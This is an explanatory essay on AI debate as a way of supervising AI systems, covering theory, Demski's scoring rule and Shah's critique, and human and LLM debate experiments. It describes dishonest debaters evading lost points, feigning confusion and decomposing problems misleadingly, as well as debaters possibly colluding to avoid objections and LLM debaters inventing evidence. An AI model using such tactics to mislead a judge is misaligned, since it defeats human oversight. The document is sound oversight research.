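# Whether AI debate works when debaters never concede a lost point

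## What is AI debate, and does it need anyone to concede?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do, or can compute less, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that the opponent of a false answer would find its flaw, and that a judge who could not have found the flaw alone would recognise it once the opponent pointed it out.

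A debater rewarded only for winning has no reason to help with that last step. It can deny the flaw, change the subject or reinterpret its earlier statements until the debate ends. Whether this ruins the method depends on what it requires from the losing debater.

### The 2018 proposal

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides who won under an instruction such as "reward whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning. Neither debater has to lie in the proposal, since they choose their own answers and may choose the same one. But experimenters usually assign the sides, so one debater has to defend a wrong answer.

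Debaters are trained by self-play, the method that produced superhuman programs for chess and Go. One model argues both sides of many debates and learns from the results. People could not judge that many debates, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most of the debates. After training, users can take the model's opening answer without running a debate, because the model should have learned to give answers it can defend.

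AI debate depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as empirical, and it could hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. If it holds, they hope that honesty is the best strategy for both sides once neither can gain by changing how it plays.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows only the line of argument that the debaters think is most decisive, so it never covers the beaches or the weather in February. Similarly, a single game between two strong Go players gives a novice evidence about which opening was better.

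A debater that sees no way of changing the judge's mind can concede by "resigning", which ends the debate. A debater that drops its argument for a new one (Alice saying "wait, no, Hawaii") has also admitted defeat and should lose. But when the only outcomes are a win or a loss, a losing debater has no reason to resign. If there is a 5% chance that the judge will miss an error, the debater that made it wins 5% of the time by continuing and never by resigning. Irving and colleagues expected losing debaters to gamble, possibly by misleading the judge, much as a Go player who is behind starts a large fight because a complicated position offers some chance of winning. They suggested graded scores in place of a plain win or loss as a partial remedy.

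Some later experimenters have preferred that a losing debater keep arguing. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) penalized judges slightly for each extra round but did not penalize debaters, because a debater who expected to lose might otherwise argue badly on purpose to end the debate sooner.

### Why the theory never asks for a concession

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a theorem about an idealised version of debate, in which a computer program H replaces the human judge. H must finish in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can answer the questions in a class called P. With one adviser supplying evidence to check, H can also confirm a "yes" to questions in the class NP. For example, H can quickly check a plan that seats 200 wedding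 guests so that no two enemies share a table, even though finding such a plan may take an extremely long time.

Now add an opponent. Alice wins if there is some statement she can make such that, for every reply Bob could give, H still rules in her favour. Each further pair of turns adds another layer of the same kind:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Here q is the question, the x's are the debaters' statements in order, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of q, then debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. One example is who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play.

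The theoretical result doesn't depend on Bob conceding or otherwise behaving well. The symbol ∀ means that Alice's winning strategy has to beat every reply Bob could give, including flat denial, evasion and nonsense.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a debate the judge has to read. In one of its protocols, Alice writes out the value of every logic gate in a computation. Bob then either accepts them all or points to one gate he says is wrong, and the judge checks that gate against its two inputs. For a computation of a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits. If Alice's computation is correct, the verdict is the same whether Bob accepts it or accuses a correct gate, so it doesn't matter whether he concedes.

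These results concern what good strategies exist. Irving and colleagues call their theorem an analogy because its judge never makes a mistake and its debaters have unlimited computing power. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, add that training may never find a winning strategy even if one exists. In their model, the debaters do not know the judge's standards and have to learn them from verdicts. The paper constructs cases in which opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a bounded number of mistakes. So the PSPACE theorem removes one worry about debaters who refuse to concede a lost point, but only in the ideal game, and it leaves open whether real training comes close to that game.

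### Losing a point, admitting it, and the judge seeing it

Talk of "losing an argument" runs together several events that can happen separately.

A *lost point* is a claim against which someone has made a correct objection that its defender cannot truthfully answer. Whether a point is lost depends on the claim, the objection and the facts, not on anyone's opinion of them. A *concession* is a debater's explicit statement, binding for the rest of the debate, that an opponent's claim or objection stands. A point can be lost without the debater conceding it or the judge noticing.

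In the holiday example, whether Bob has lost the point can differ from what the judge believes and from whether Bob concedes. When Alice mentions the passport, the judge may well think Bob is beaten, but he has not lost the point because expedited service exists. Bob could still concede by mistake if he forgot about that service. If the service did not exist, Bob's case for Bali would be lost from the moment Alice objected, even if he kept insisting that a passport can be had in two weeks. The judge might believe him, or might rule for Alice while he is still protesting.

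The debaters' payoffs depend only on the judge's verdict, so a concession matters only to the extent that the judge needs it to see that a point is lost. In some debates, the judge can see this without a concession.

### Eight numbers

Irving and colleagues illustrate this kind of debate with the task of counting prime numbers. The same mechanism works on something much smaller. Take the list

3, 7, 4, 6, 8, 2, 9, 1

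which sums to 40. The dishonest debater says 41. The judge has no time to add up the list, but can look up one number in it and can check whether two totals add to a third. Under the rules, the debater who states a total must then give a total for each half of the list. The opponent picks the half it disputes, and that half becomes the subject of the next round. This narrowing is called *recursion*.

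| Numbers in dispute | True total | Dishonest debater's total | Its totals for the two halves | Half the honest debater picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 4, 6, 8, 2, 9, 1 | 40 | 41 | 20 and 21 | 8, 2, 9, 1 |
| 8, 2, 9, 1 | 20 | 21 | 11 and 10 | 8, 2 |
| 8, 2 | 10 | 11 | 9 and 2 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 9 | – | – |

After three splits, the dishonest debater has committed to the claim that the fifth number on the list is 9. The debate ends when the judge checks that number and finds it is 8.

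The dishonest debater could not avoid losing. The two true half-totals add up to 40, so a debater who sticks to 41 must misstate at least one of them. Misstating both only gives the honest debater more to choose from. If the half-totals don't add up to 41, the judge can catch the error by adding them, and a debater who refuses to give any forfeits the game. The same reasoning applies in every round, so each split leaves a false claim, and the last one is about a single number.

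The dishonest debater can deny everything, call the honest debater incompetent after each round, and insist to the end that the total is 41, but this doesn't change which number the judge looks up or what is written there. Refusing to concede also fails when the honest debater says the total is 40 and a dishonest opponent disputes it. The honest debater gives the true total for every half the opponent can pick, so the debate ends at a number the honest debater stated correctly.

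Doubling the length of the list adds only one split, so a list of a million numbers needs about twenty splits. In the prime-counting version, Alice states how many primes there are up to a huge number and Bob disputes her count for one half of the range. They keep halving the disputed range until one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

Computer scientists outside AI safety use the same device. *Refereed delegation of computation* describes protocols in which a weak client can give a computation to several servers and get the right answer as long as one of them is honest. Some blockchain systems also process transactions away from the main chain and let others challenge the results. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a challenge in which the two parties keep halving the disputed computation until one instruction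 is left. A program on the main chain then decides who was right, and the loser forfeits its deposit whether or not it agrees with the decision. One such protocol, BoLD, has run on Ethereum since February 2025. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an attacker could steal around $10 billion in assets by getting a false claim confirmed. It studies what it would cost to crowd out the defender's replies, which would gain the attacker more than arguing would.

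### When refusing to concede is harmless

Denial did no damage in the eight-number game because the game met three conditions:

- the debate ended at a step the judge could check;
- the honest debater could locate the error;
- the judge decided on that step.

Take away any one of them and denial can start to pay.

If the debate stops after the first split, one debater says that the second half sums to 21, the other says 20, and the judge can't tell who is right. The same happens if nobody may look at the list. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin came up heads is useless if nobody ever uncovers it. Many real questions have no obvious equivalent of looking up a number. They imagine debaters narrowing a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long to one small inference about objects the judge has never heard of. The judge might still be able to check the logic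 of that inference, but Irving and colleagues admit that the idea will leave readers uneasy. And if an argument has no natural stopping place, the losing side can keep replying indefinitely.

A debater can know that a claim is false without being able to find the error behind it. Suppose the honest debater has learned from a reliable record that the total is 40, but cannot add up either half. It knows that 41 is false but has to guess which half contains the error. If the dishonest debater misstates only one half each time, guessing leads to the false number in about one of every eight debates. With a million numbers, the chance is about one in a million. Otherwise the debate ends at a true number and the honest debater loses. The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026)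 describes how researchers later encountered the problem with limited debaters, in obfuscated arguments, which have a false conclusion but a faulty step that neither side can find. The dishonest debater then hardly needs to deny anything, because nobody can identify what it should concede.

The condition on the judge may be the easiest to overlook, because the number game meets it automatically. A person reading a long transcript can find the decisive step and still vote based on something else, such as how confident each side sounded. Under the 2018 rules, one demonstrated flaw is enough to defeat a debater's case, however many other arguments the debater made. Irving and colleagues worried that judges would find this unnatural and would keep believing an emotionally convincing point even after the debater who made it was caught misleading them on another. A concession would help here by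 showing a wavering judge that the point is settled.

The judge's errors also do more harm in training than you would expect from their number. In the learning model of Lechner and colleagues, good debaters could learn some problems with d mistakes if every verdict were right, but k wrong verdicts force them to make mistakes in proportion to d times k.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out the argument a developer might one day make that a system trained by debate is safe. Their sketch includes counterparts of all three conditions. They want people to judge only the last sub-question of each debate. They say this safety case must assume, among other things, that there are no obfuscated arguments and that human input is good enough to reward correct answers reliably. They do not think anyone can make the case convincingly yet.

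### The image experiment

The 2018 paper's experiment used images because language models at the time could not hold a debate. The judge was a small image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them, so a revealed pixel served the same purpose as the number that the judge looks up.

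The judge, a classifier, was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to name its digit beforehand, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images. That fell to 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. With four pixels, the honest debater won 85.2% of the time in the first version and 59.7% in the second. Neither version lets a debater concede, and the difference between them came from requiring the liar to commit to one digit.

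The experiment is modest evidence about debate between trained AI systems, because its debaters were not trained. A search program picked their pixels by trying out thousands of continuations against the actual judge. Most of the lies that worked passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the debaters could reveal only the lit pixels of the digit, so the honest side could not show an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

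A second game, designed for people, was more like the example with eight numbers. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. The players may lie, and each may reveal one real pixel per game. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot admit that, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a particular pixel, which Alice reveals. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can expose her by revealing it, so Irving and colleagues count his failure to do so as an admission that she told the truth, whatever he says.

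The honest player usually won, but these were informal games and the paper gives no tally. According to OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information. They did this to be fair to the liar, because people find it hard to make up a detailed lie, though a capable AI system may find it easier.

### What to compare debate with

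A judge who reaches the right answer after a debate might have reached it alone or with the help of a single adviser. Michael and colleagues introduced the usual comparison, which they call *consultancy*. The judge sees the same two answers but talks to only one expert, who argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. The consultant may write twice as much per round as a debater, so that the judge gets the same amount of text either way. Consultancy exaggerates a weakness of training chatbots on human ratings, a common practice that can teach a model to sound right when the raters cannot tell whether it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

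An adviser who must defend falsehoods half the time is rather easy for debate to beat, and some researchers have used versions that handicap the adviser less. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes one such version, open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to support.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) adds a tougher baseline called *double consultancy*, which is the more useful comparison for the question of concession. The judge reads two advisers arguing for opposing answers, as in a debate, but neither adviser sees what the other wrote. Neither can object to the other's points, so there is nothing to concede. Any advantage that debate has over double consultancy must come from the debaters answering each other. If judges do no better with debate, the objections did not help them, either because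 the honest debater missed the flaws in the opposing argument or because the other side persuaded the judges to overlook them.

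## If the losing side can always reply, why should honesty win?

Denial was useless in the eight-number game because the judge could look up the last number. Many arguments in ordinary language never reach a point the judge can check like that, and a debater who has run out of true things to say can usually keep replying. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), Abram Demski asked what could make honesty win in such arguments. *Factored cognition* is the idea that people can break a hard question into pieces small enough to check, as the debaters did with the list of numbers. Demski was unsure how widely that idea applies and wanted an argument for debate that didn't depend on it.

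Demski also assumed a fallible judge, unlike the one in the PSPACE theorem. In Demski's example, a person planning a travelling salesman's route with an AI adviser approves, without checking the distances, any route the adviser calls "peaceful" or "democratic". Demski grants that this is a little absurd but says experiments have found similar effects in people. The judge in this model does correct a mistake once somebody explains it well enough.

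A *defeater* is an argument that makes the judge reject the argument before it. A defeater can be correct or misleading. Demski assumes that every bad argument has a defeater that explains what is wrong with it. A misleading defeater is itself a bad argument, so it has one too. The assumption extends a hypothesis of the researcher Stuart Armstrong, that whenever an outcome violates people's values, there is some way to explain to them why it is bad. Demski thinks it could be true or false, but finds it hard to say what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way that nobody could describe.

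If the assumption holds, the judge doesn't have to stay fooled, as long as the debaters give the right explanations and stay quiet when they have none. But ordinary scoring gives them little reason to stay quiet.

### The last word

Suppose every argument, true or false, has some reply that briefly convinces the judge. In a win-or-lose debate, a debater that is behind is certain to lose if it concedes, but replying puts it ahead until its opponent answers. The lead changes every turn, and whichever debater speaks last wins.

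If both sides know in advance which turn is the last, they also know who will win. Demski has the debate stop at random instead, which makes the result close to a coin toss. Say it stops after each turn with probability p, and both debaters always find a convincing reply. A debater who replies wins at once if the debate stops there. Otherwise the debate also has to continue past the opponent's turn before it can speak again. Its chance of winning, W, is therefore

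W = p + (1 − p)² W, which gives W = 1 / (2 − p).

With a 10% chance of stopping after each turn, W is about 53%. So a debater that has run out of honest arguments can turn a certain loss into a slightly better than even chance of winning by making something up. W is the same whether the debater's answer is right or wrong.

Speaking last can be an advantage even when nobody lies. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simple model in which the world is a list of facts and each argument truthfully reveals one of them. The judge hears up to N facts from each side and draws the correct conclusion from them. One debater wants the judge's final estimate to be high and the other wants it low. Going second can only help a debater, because it picks each fact after seeing the opponent's choice. Deciding who starts by coin toss makes the game fair to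 the debaters, but they can still do equally well with any answer in a range, and some of those answers may be wrong.

In their model, the problem disappears if the question depends on at most N facts, because either debater can then reveal everything relevant, and the other side can't change the conclusion by choosing which facts to present. If more than N facts are relevant, a debater can mislead the judge by choosing which true things to say.

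### Charging for a bad reply

Demski's remedy is to score every turn separately. After a debater speaks, the judge assesses the new argument as though nobody will answer it. If it seems to defeat the previous argument, the debater gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0. Points add up over the debate, which ends at random or when neither side has more to say.

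Consider a debater who has just lost 2 points and has a reply that the judge will accept for now. Let q be the chance that the opponent's next turn defeats this reply. Looking only one step ahead, the reply is worth

1 − 2q,

and conceding is worth 0. The debater should reply if q is below one half and concede if q is above it.

The penalty has to be larger than the reward for this to work. If the penalty were only 1 point, the reply would be worth 1 − q, which is never negative. At worst, the debater would gain a point and then lose it again, so nobody would have a reason to concede.

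| Chance that the next turn defeats the reply | Value of replying, penalty of 2 | Value of replying, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| 40% | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 50% | 0 | +0.5 |
| 60% | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| 90% | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| 100% | −1 | 0 |

A reply keeps its point if the debate stops before the opponent can answer it. If the debate stops with probability p, and the opponent would defeat the reply with probability r if it continued, then the chance that the reply is defeated is q = (1 − p) × r. Suppose the opponent is certain to expose a lie if the debate continues. With a 10% chance of stopping after each turn, q is 90%, and the lie loses 0.8 points on average under Demski's rule. With a penalty of 1, the same lie would gain 0.1 points on average, which is why Demski rejected that version. But with a 60% chance of stopping, q falls to 40% and the lie gains points on average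 even with the larger penalty, so the rule deters such lies only if debates usually continue after each turn.

The calculation also assumes that the judge will accept the reply. If a debater is unsure of that, Demski's rough condition for replying is that the debater's chance of convincing the judge should be more than twice its chance of losing the point afterwards.

Adding up the points also lets a debater drop a lie without making its position worse. In a win-or-lose debate, a debater that has told one lie has to defend it or lose everything. Under Demski's rule, it has lost the 2 points whatever it does next, so its incentives late in the debate are the same as at the beginning.

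Demski concludes that the game has an honest *equilibrium*, where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. In this equilibrium, both debaters argue honestly and concede when they have no honest argument. If one tries a fake defeater instead, its opponent will probably answer with a real one on the next turn, so it does better to stay honest. However, there may be other equilibria, and Demski doesn't claim to know how to train debaters to reach the honest one.

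### A kitten or a box of donuts

Demski illustrates the rule with someone who has found a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first AI system suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move soon and the next apartment might not allow pets. It instead recommends bringing donuts to work every day until the money runs out, so that everyone will like the person. The judge finds this convincing, so the second system gets 1 point and the first loses 2.

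The first system answers that the person's friend Sally would take the kitten if necessary, and that their health-conscious colleagues would barely touch the donuts. This convinces the judge again. The first system gains 1 point, and the second loses 2 and concedes.

Both systems finish on −1, although the kitten is the proposal left standing. The second system would have finished on 0 if it had conceded at the start. With a penalty of 1, it would have had no reason to concede, because it would have finished on 0 either way and would have been a point ahead if the debate had stopped after the donuts.

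Suppose the second system had thought of falsely claiming that Sally is allergic to cats. It was behind, so in a win-or-lose debate this might have been its only chance of winning. Under Demski's rule, the lie would have gained it a point but probably lost it 2 more, so it conceded.

### What Shah disputed

In the comments under Demski's post, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned the remedy. Shah accepted that a dishonest debater would cling to a lost argument, but didn't think this meant the debater would win. In Shah's view, the outcome depends on whether the honest side eventually says something that has no convincing answer.

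Suppose a liar might answer the first few true arguments, but the honest debater eventually makes one that no lie can answer. If the debate is long enough to reach that argument, ordinary win-or-lose scoring already favours honesty, and honesty is the only equilibrium, as Demski agreed. The special scoring therefore adds nothing in this case.

Suppose instead that every honest argument has a convincing false answer. Every statement in the debate can then be defeated, and nothing in the game distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones. Shah argued that no scoring rule relying on the judge could then make honesty the only equilibrium, because any honest strategy would have an equally good counterpart that is sometimes dishonest. Shah expected that if the debaters were clever enough, either the second would concede whatever the first said or both would keep replying until the debate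 stopped. Demski agreed with this too.

These two points remove most of the reason for the rule. Demski introduced it to deal with a dishonest debater who can argue forever, but if debaters can do that, the judge can't tell which equilibrium they are in.

Shah's other objection was that the penalty could silence the honest debater. Suppose the first debater opens with a false proposal. The second knows what is wrong with it, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will reply with a convincing lie. The expected score for objecting is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2 points, so the second debater concedes and the false proposal stands. With the smaller penalty, or in an ordinary debate, the second debater would have objected.

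Demski called this "really bad". To prevent it, every lying reply must have less than a 50% chance of succeeding, which Demski thought was a demanding condition. Demski suggested that the liar might hold back for fear of losing another 2 points. This only works if the debaters are already fairly honest, and Demski admitted having no reason to assume they would be.

Changing the size of the penalty doesn't solve this. With a penalty of L points, a debater should concede when q, the chance that their reply is defeated, is above 1/L. A penalty of 4 points would therefore deter any reply, true or false, with more than a 25% chance of defeat. The rule can separate true replies from false ones only if q is usually above the threshold for false replies and below it for true ones, which depends on the judge and the subject.

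Demski was still partly worried about ordinary scoring. When the first debater has told the truth, the second can either concede or lie. If lying starts an exchange that each side wins half the time, and conceding earns no more than that, the second debater has no reason to prefer honesty. Demski pointed out that a strategy of lying only to avoid conceding could then spread during training. Shah agreed that honesty would be a weak equilibrium in that case, and that it would be weaker the more often true claims have convincing false answers.

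### Whose argument does the debate follow?

Shah and Demski also disagreed about why an honest argument should come to an end. Shah had in mind a debate in which one side breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other has to dispute one of them. Each dispute brings the debate closer to something the judge can check, as in the number game. Demski replied that a debater in an open discussion can object without disputing any particular claim.

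Demski's example is an argument over 2 + 2. The honest debater says the answer is 4 and breaks the sum into three easier ones. Its opponent replies that 2 + 3 is 6, so 2 + 2 must be one less, which is 5, but doesn't say which of the three easier sums is wrong. When asked where the honest argument fails, the opponent says it doesn't know, but that something must be wrong because its own argument is sound. It then invites the honest debater to find the error in its argument.

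The error is easy to see here, since 2 + 3 is not 6, but the dishonest debater can defend that step the same way, by claiming that 2 + 4 is 7, and so on without end. Each step follows from the next, and the debate stops before it reaches a falsehood the judge can recognise. If the debate had unlimited length, the honest side could ask how long the argument will be and catch a contradiction later, but in a finite debate the liar can name a very large number or avoid the question.

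Shah preferred rules that make each debater address the other's argument. When Demski answered that the published rules still let a dishonest debater steer the debate towards its own claims, Shah suggested following both sides' arguments in parallel, which would only take twice the work. Demski accepted that a fix like this would not be hard to make. Part of their disagreement was therefore about which rules they were discussing, since stricter rules may prevent a debater from evading a lost point indefinitely, as free conversation allows.

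Li and colleagues show that, in theory, strict rules can make honesty a *dominant strategy*, one that is best against every possible opponent. In their protocol, a debater defending a correct original claim can win by breaking every claim down honestly and correctly, whatever its opponent does. This result is much stronger than the one Demski hoped for, because an honest debater in Demski's game does well only if it expects the other to be honest too. But the guarantee covers only claims that the debaters can break down in the way the protocol requires, and Demski was trying to find an argument for the others.

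Shah also had to withdraw a claim, which was that Demski's assumption about defeaters implied a form of factored cognition, so Demski was relying on it after all. Demski replied by asking what Plato ate for lunch two days before meeting Socrates. If he ate fish but no evidence survives, "fish" is the correct answer, but there is no argument for it that anyone could break into pieces and check. Shah said the honest answer would then be that nobody can know. They eventually agreed that Shah had been using a narrower meaning of "correct", and that their main points had little to do with factored cognition.

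Demski later added a note conceding that the post doesn't give much of an argument for the new scoring. By then Demski thought that the −2 penalty would help only in rather strange circumstances, but that clinging to a lost argument could still be a real problem.

### Are true replies easier to find?

As a fallback, Demski assumed that debaters find true answers to false arguments much more easily than convincing false answers to true ones, even if such false answers always exist. A debater in training would then meet honest replies far more often than good lies. Once honest debating was strong enough, small steps towards lying would fail because the debater would lie badly at first. To succeed, it would have to "invent the whole art of lying", as Demski put it, in a single step of training.

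Shah agreed that a difference in difficulty could make debaters honest in practice. This is weaker than an argument that honesty wins in equilibrium, where each debater already knows the best lies available to the other, so it doesn't matter how hard they were to find. Demski noted that it would be hard to become confident in such an assumption about training, and ended up with somewhat less faith in debate.

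Even if convincing lies are hard to find, it isn't clear that this helps the case for the penalty, because a dishonest debater will then run out of them and ordinary scoring should be enough.

Another commenter doubted that the truth has this advantage. In street arguments about religion, one side says you can't explain where the universe came from without God, and the other asks who created God. Both sides have plenty of short, plausible things to say, and the commenter thought that fully explaining why the first argument fails would take far longer than making it. There may also be many more lies than truths. These debates are between people rather than trained AI systems, but they are a reason not to take Demski's assumption for granted.

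A judge might be able to use the number of arguments on each side directly. Heckett (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, considers debaters who only want to win and whose available arguments depend on the facts. In one example, a politician listens to two economists, each of whom looks for countries that support a policy or count against it. The politician could announce that examples will count for more if the country's name has seven letters. This rule has nothing to do with economics, but it favours the economist who has more examples to choose from.

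Suppose one name in ten qualifies. An economist with ten examples has a 65% chance of having at least one that fits, and an economist with three has a 27% chance. The politician learns something about how much evidence each side has without evaluating any of it. This rule serves Demski's purpose only if the honest side has more material. If plausible falsehoods are easier to find than truths, both the rule and the 2-point penalty favour the liar.

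### Should the debaters ever want the same thing?

Vojtěch Kovařík had argued the opposite of Demski's view a few months earlier, in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020). According to Kovařík, a debater will reliably look for flaws in its opponent's answer only if whatever hurts the opponent helps the debater. If the two have anything to gain together, they may prefer not to point out a flaw.

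Kovařík imagines a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Mentioning the flaw would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but there is a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should mention the flaw if confusion means a draw, but keep quiet if the designers discourage muddled debates by making both sides lose.

Suppose each debater starts with a 50% chance of winning, and mentioning the flaw raises that to 55% if the judge isn't confused. With a 10% chance of confusion, the debater who mentions it has a 0.9 × 55% = 49.5% chance of winning outright. If confusion leads to a draw that counts as half a win, it adds another 5 points, for a total of 54.5%, compared with 50% for staying silent. If confusion means that both lose, the total is only 49.5%, and the debater is slightly better off saying nothing. This seemingly sensible penalty for confusion therefore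 gives the debater a reason not to tell the judge about a fatal flaw.

Demski replied that this is mainly an argument against penalising unclear debates, which the +1/−2 rule doesn't do. But Demski took the wider point seriously. Every successful reply gives one side 1 point and takes 2 from the other, so their combined score falls by 1. If debaters can always find a fake defeater, the game resembles a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by harming the other but both do better if neither does. Two debaters who understood this could agree never to object to anything.

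Demski did not think that training would necessarily teach debaters to collude. If the reward for each turn depends only on the judge's reaction and the next reply, a debater has no reason to hold back now in return for favours later. Demski allowed that a trained system might still develop longer-term aims of its own and collude to achieve them.

In the honest equilibrium, the second debater concedes as soon as the first gives a good answer. Nobody can tell from the transcript whether it conceded because the answer was right or to avoid being attacked. Training also produces few long debates, so the debaters get little of the practice they need in answering dishonest objections.

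Demski saw one advantage in letting both debaters be honest. If researchers had a tool that detected lying inside a neural network, they could penalise lying by either player. In an ordinary debate, Demski argued, this might stop training from working, since one of the players is supposed to lie. Irving and colleagues do let both debaters choose the same answer, but neither can then win by choosing it. The advantage Demski saw also disappears if the rules make the second debater propose an alternative when the first has already given the best answer.

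Theorists have mostly kept the debaters' payoffs strictly opposed. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines debate as a zero-sum game and counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. Demski's rule would fail that test because it allows dishonest equilibria alongside the honest one.

Strictly opposed payoffs don't guarantee success either. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) prove that a win-or-lose debate can settle into an equilibrium in which the debaters' statements carry no information about the answer. Even an ideal judge then does no better than it would without the debate. This is a worst case, and they acknowledge that other experiments have found informative debates. Demski's penalty doesn't obviously avoid this problem,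 since its payoffs also depend only on what the judge believes at each turn.

Their alternative asks both debaters to help the judge and to agree with each other's correct points. Chen and colleagues prove that this does at least as well as competitive debate, but their comparison favors cooperative debate because it uses the best cooperative equilibrium and the worst competitive one. A cooperative game with several equilibria could still end up in a bad one, which was the problem with Demski's game.

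They also tested the idea on language models looking for mistakes in another model's answers, using F2, a score that counts missed errors more heavily than false alarms. For four of the six pairs of models, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the stronger model alone. The competitive debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims. Cooperative debate was the only version that beat the stronger model on average.

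This is some evidence that telling debaters to accept correct points can help a judge. But Chen and colleagues changed several things at once. Their cooperative debaters also had to support claims with exact quotations, look for weaknesses in their own arguments and state how confident they were. The models were also following instructions, whereas Demski and Kovařík were arguing about what debaters would learn to do if training rewarded it. A model that agrees when asked might stop doing so once agreeing lowers its score.

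## What did human debaters do when they were losing?

Demski and Shah were guessing what a debater would do once it ran out of honest replies, but researchers at OpenAI had already watched people in that position. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates they ran in the second half of 2019, using people in place of capable AI debaters, which did not exist yet. Two similar projects followed at New York University in 2022 and 2023.

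The OpenAI team used human debaters because people can be given the same incentive as an AI system trained on human ratings. For example, a physicist can be paid for answers that look good to a layperson. Rules that kept human experts honest might therefore be useful in training AI systems.

### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same. A floating cube displaces its own weight of water, and the air adds almost no weight, so the melted ice just fills the space the cube took up below the surface.

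One debater defended the right answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means they could think of. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate, and wanted the people arguing for wrong answers to feel at a basic disadvantage.

At first, the debaters wrote free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and the judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who tended to rush. The team switched to capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably.

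Barnes and colleagues give no accuracy figures for these debates. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for work that was more like "fiddling around". Their account is therefore good evidence of what losing debaters can do, but not of how often a given tactic worked.

### Playing for time

Free-text debates, unlike the eight-number game, had no rule that forced debaters to answer. Losing debaters ignored questions or called them too vague to answer. They often repeated the best part of their case in slightly different words, and judges found it hard to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered.

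In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. An air bubble is an extreme case of uneven density, so a "yes" would probably have led to the right answer. The dishonest debater responded by asking what varying density meant and whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant. They also asked why the honest debater gave the same answer for two cases with different densities.

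According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater pretended to be confused and added the new question to gain control of the debate. But a judge who knows little physics could easily think the debater was carefully clearing up a vague question. The detail doesn't matter, because the water level stays the same at any overall density as long as the ice floats. The honest debater had to explain that and deal with the new question before returning to the original one.

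Some dishonest debaters took control of the debate from the start by breaking the problem down in a misleading way. Each of their claims could then be true even though together they led to the wrong answer, so an honest debater who checked the claims one by one would find nothing false. Barnes and colleagues noticed that honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate attacking this kind of argument than when they made a positive case.

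### One phrase with two meanings

The team tried stricter formats, including rounds devoted to a single disputed claim. Losing debaters could still escape by changing what the claim meant.

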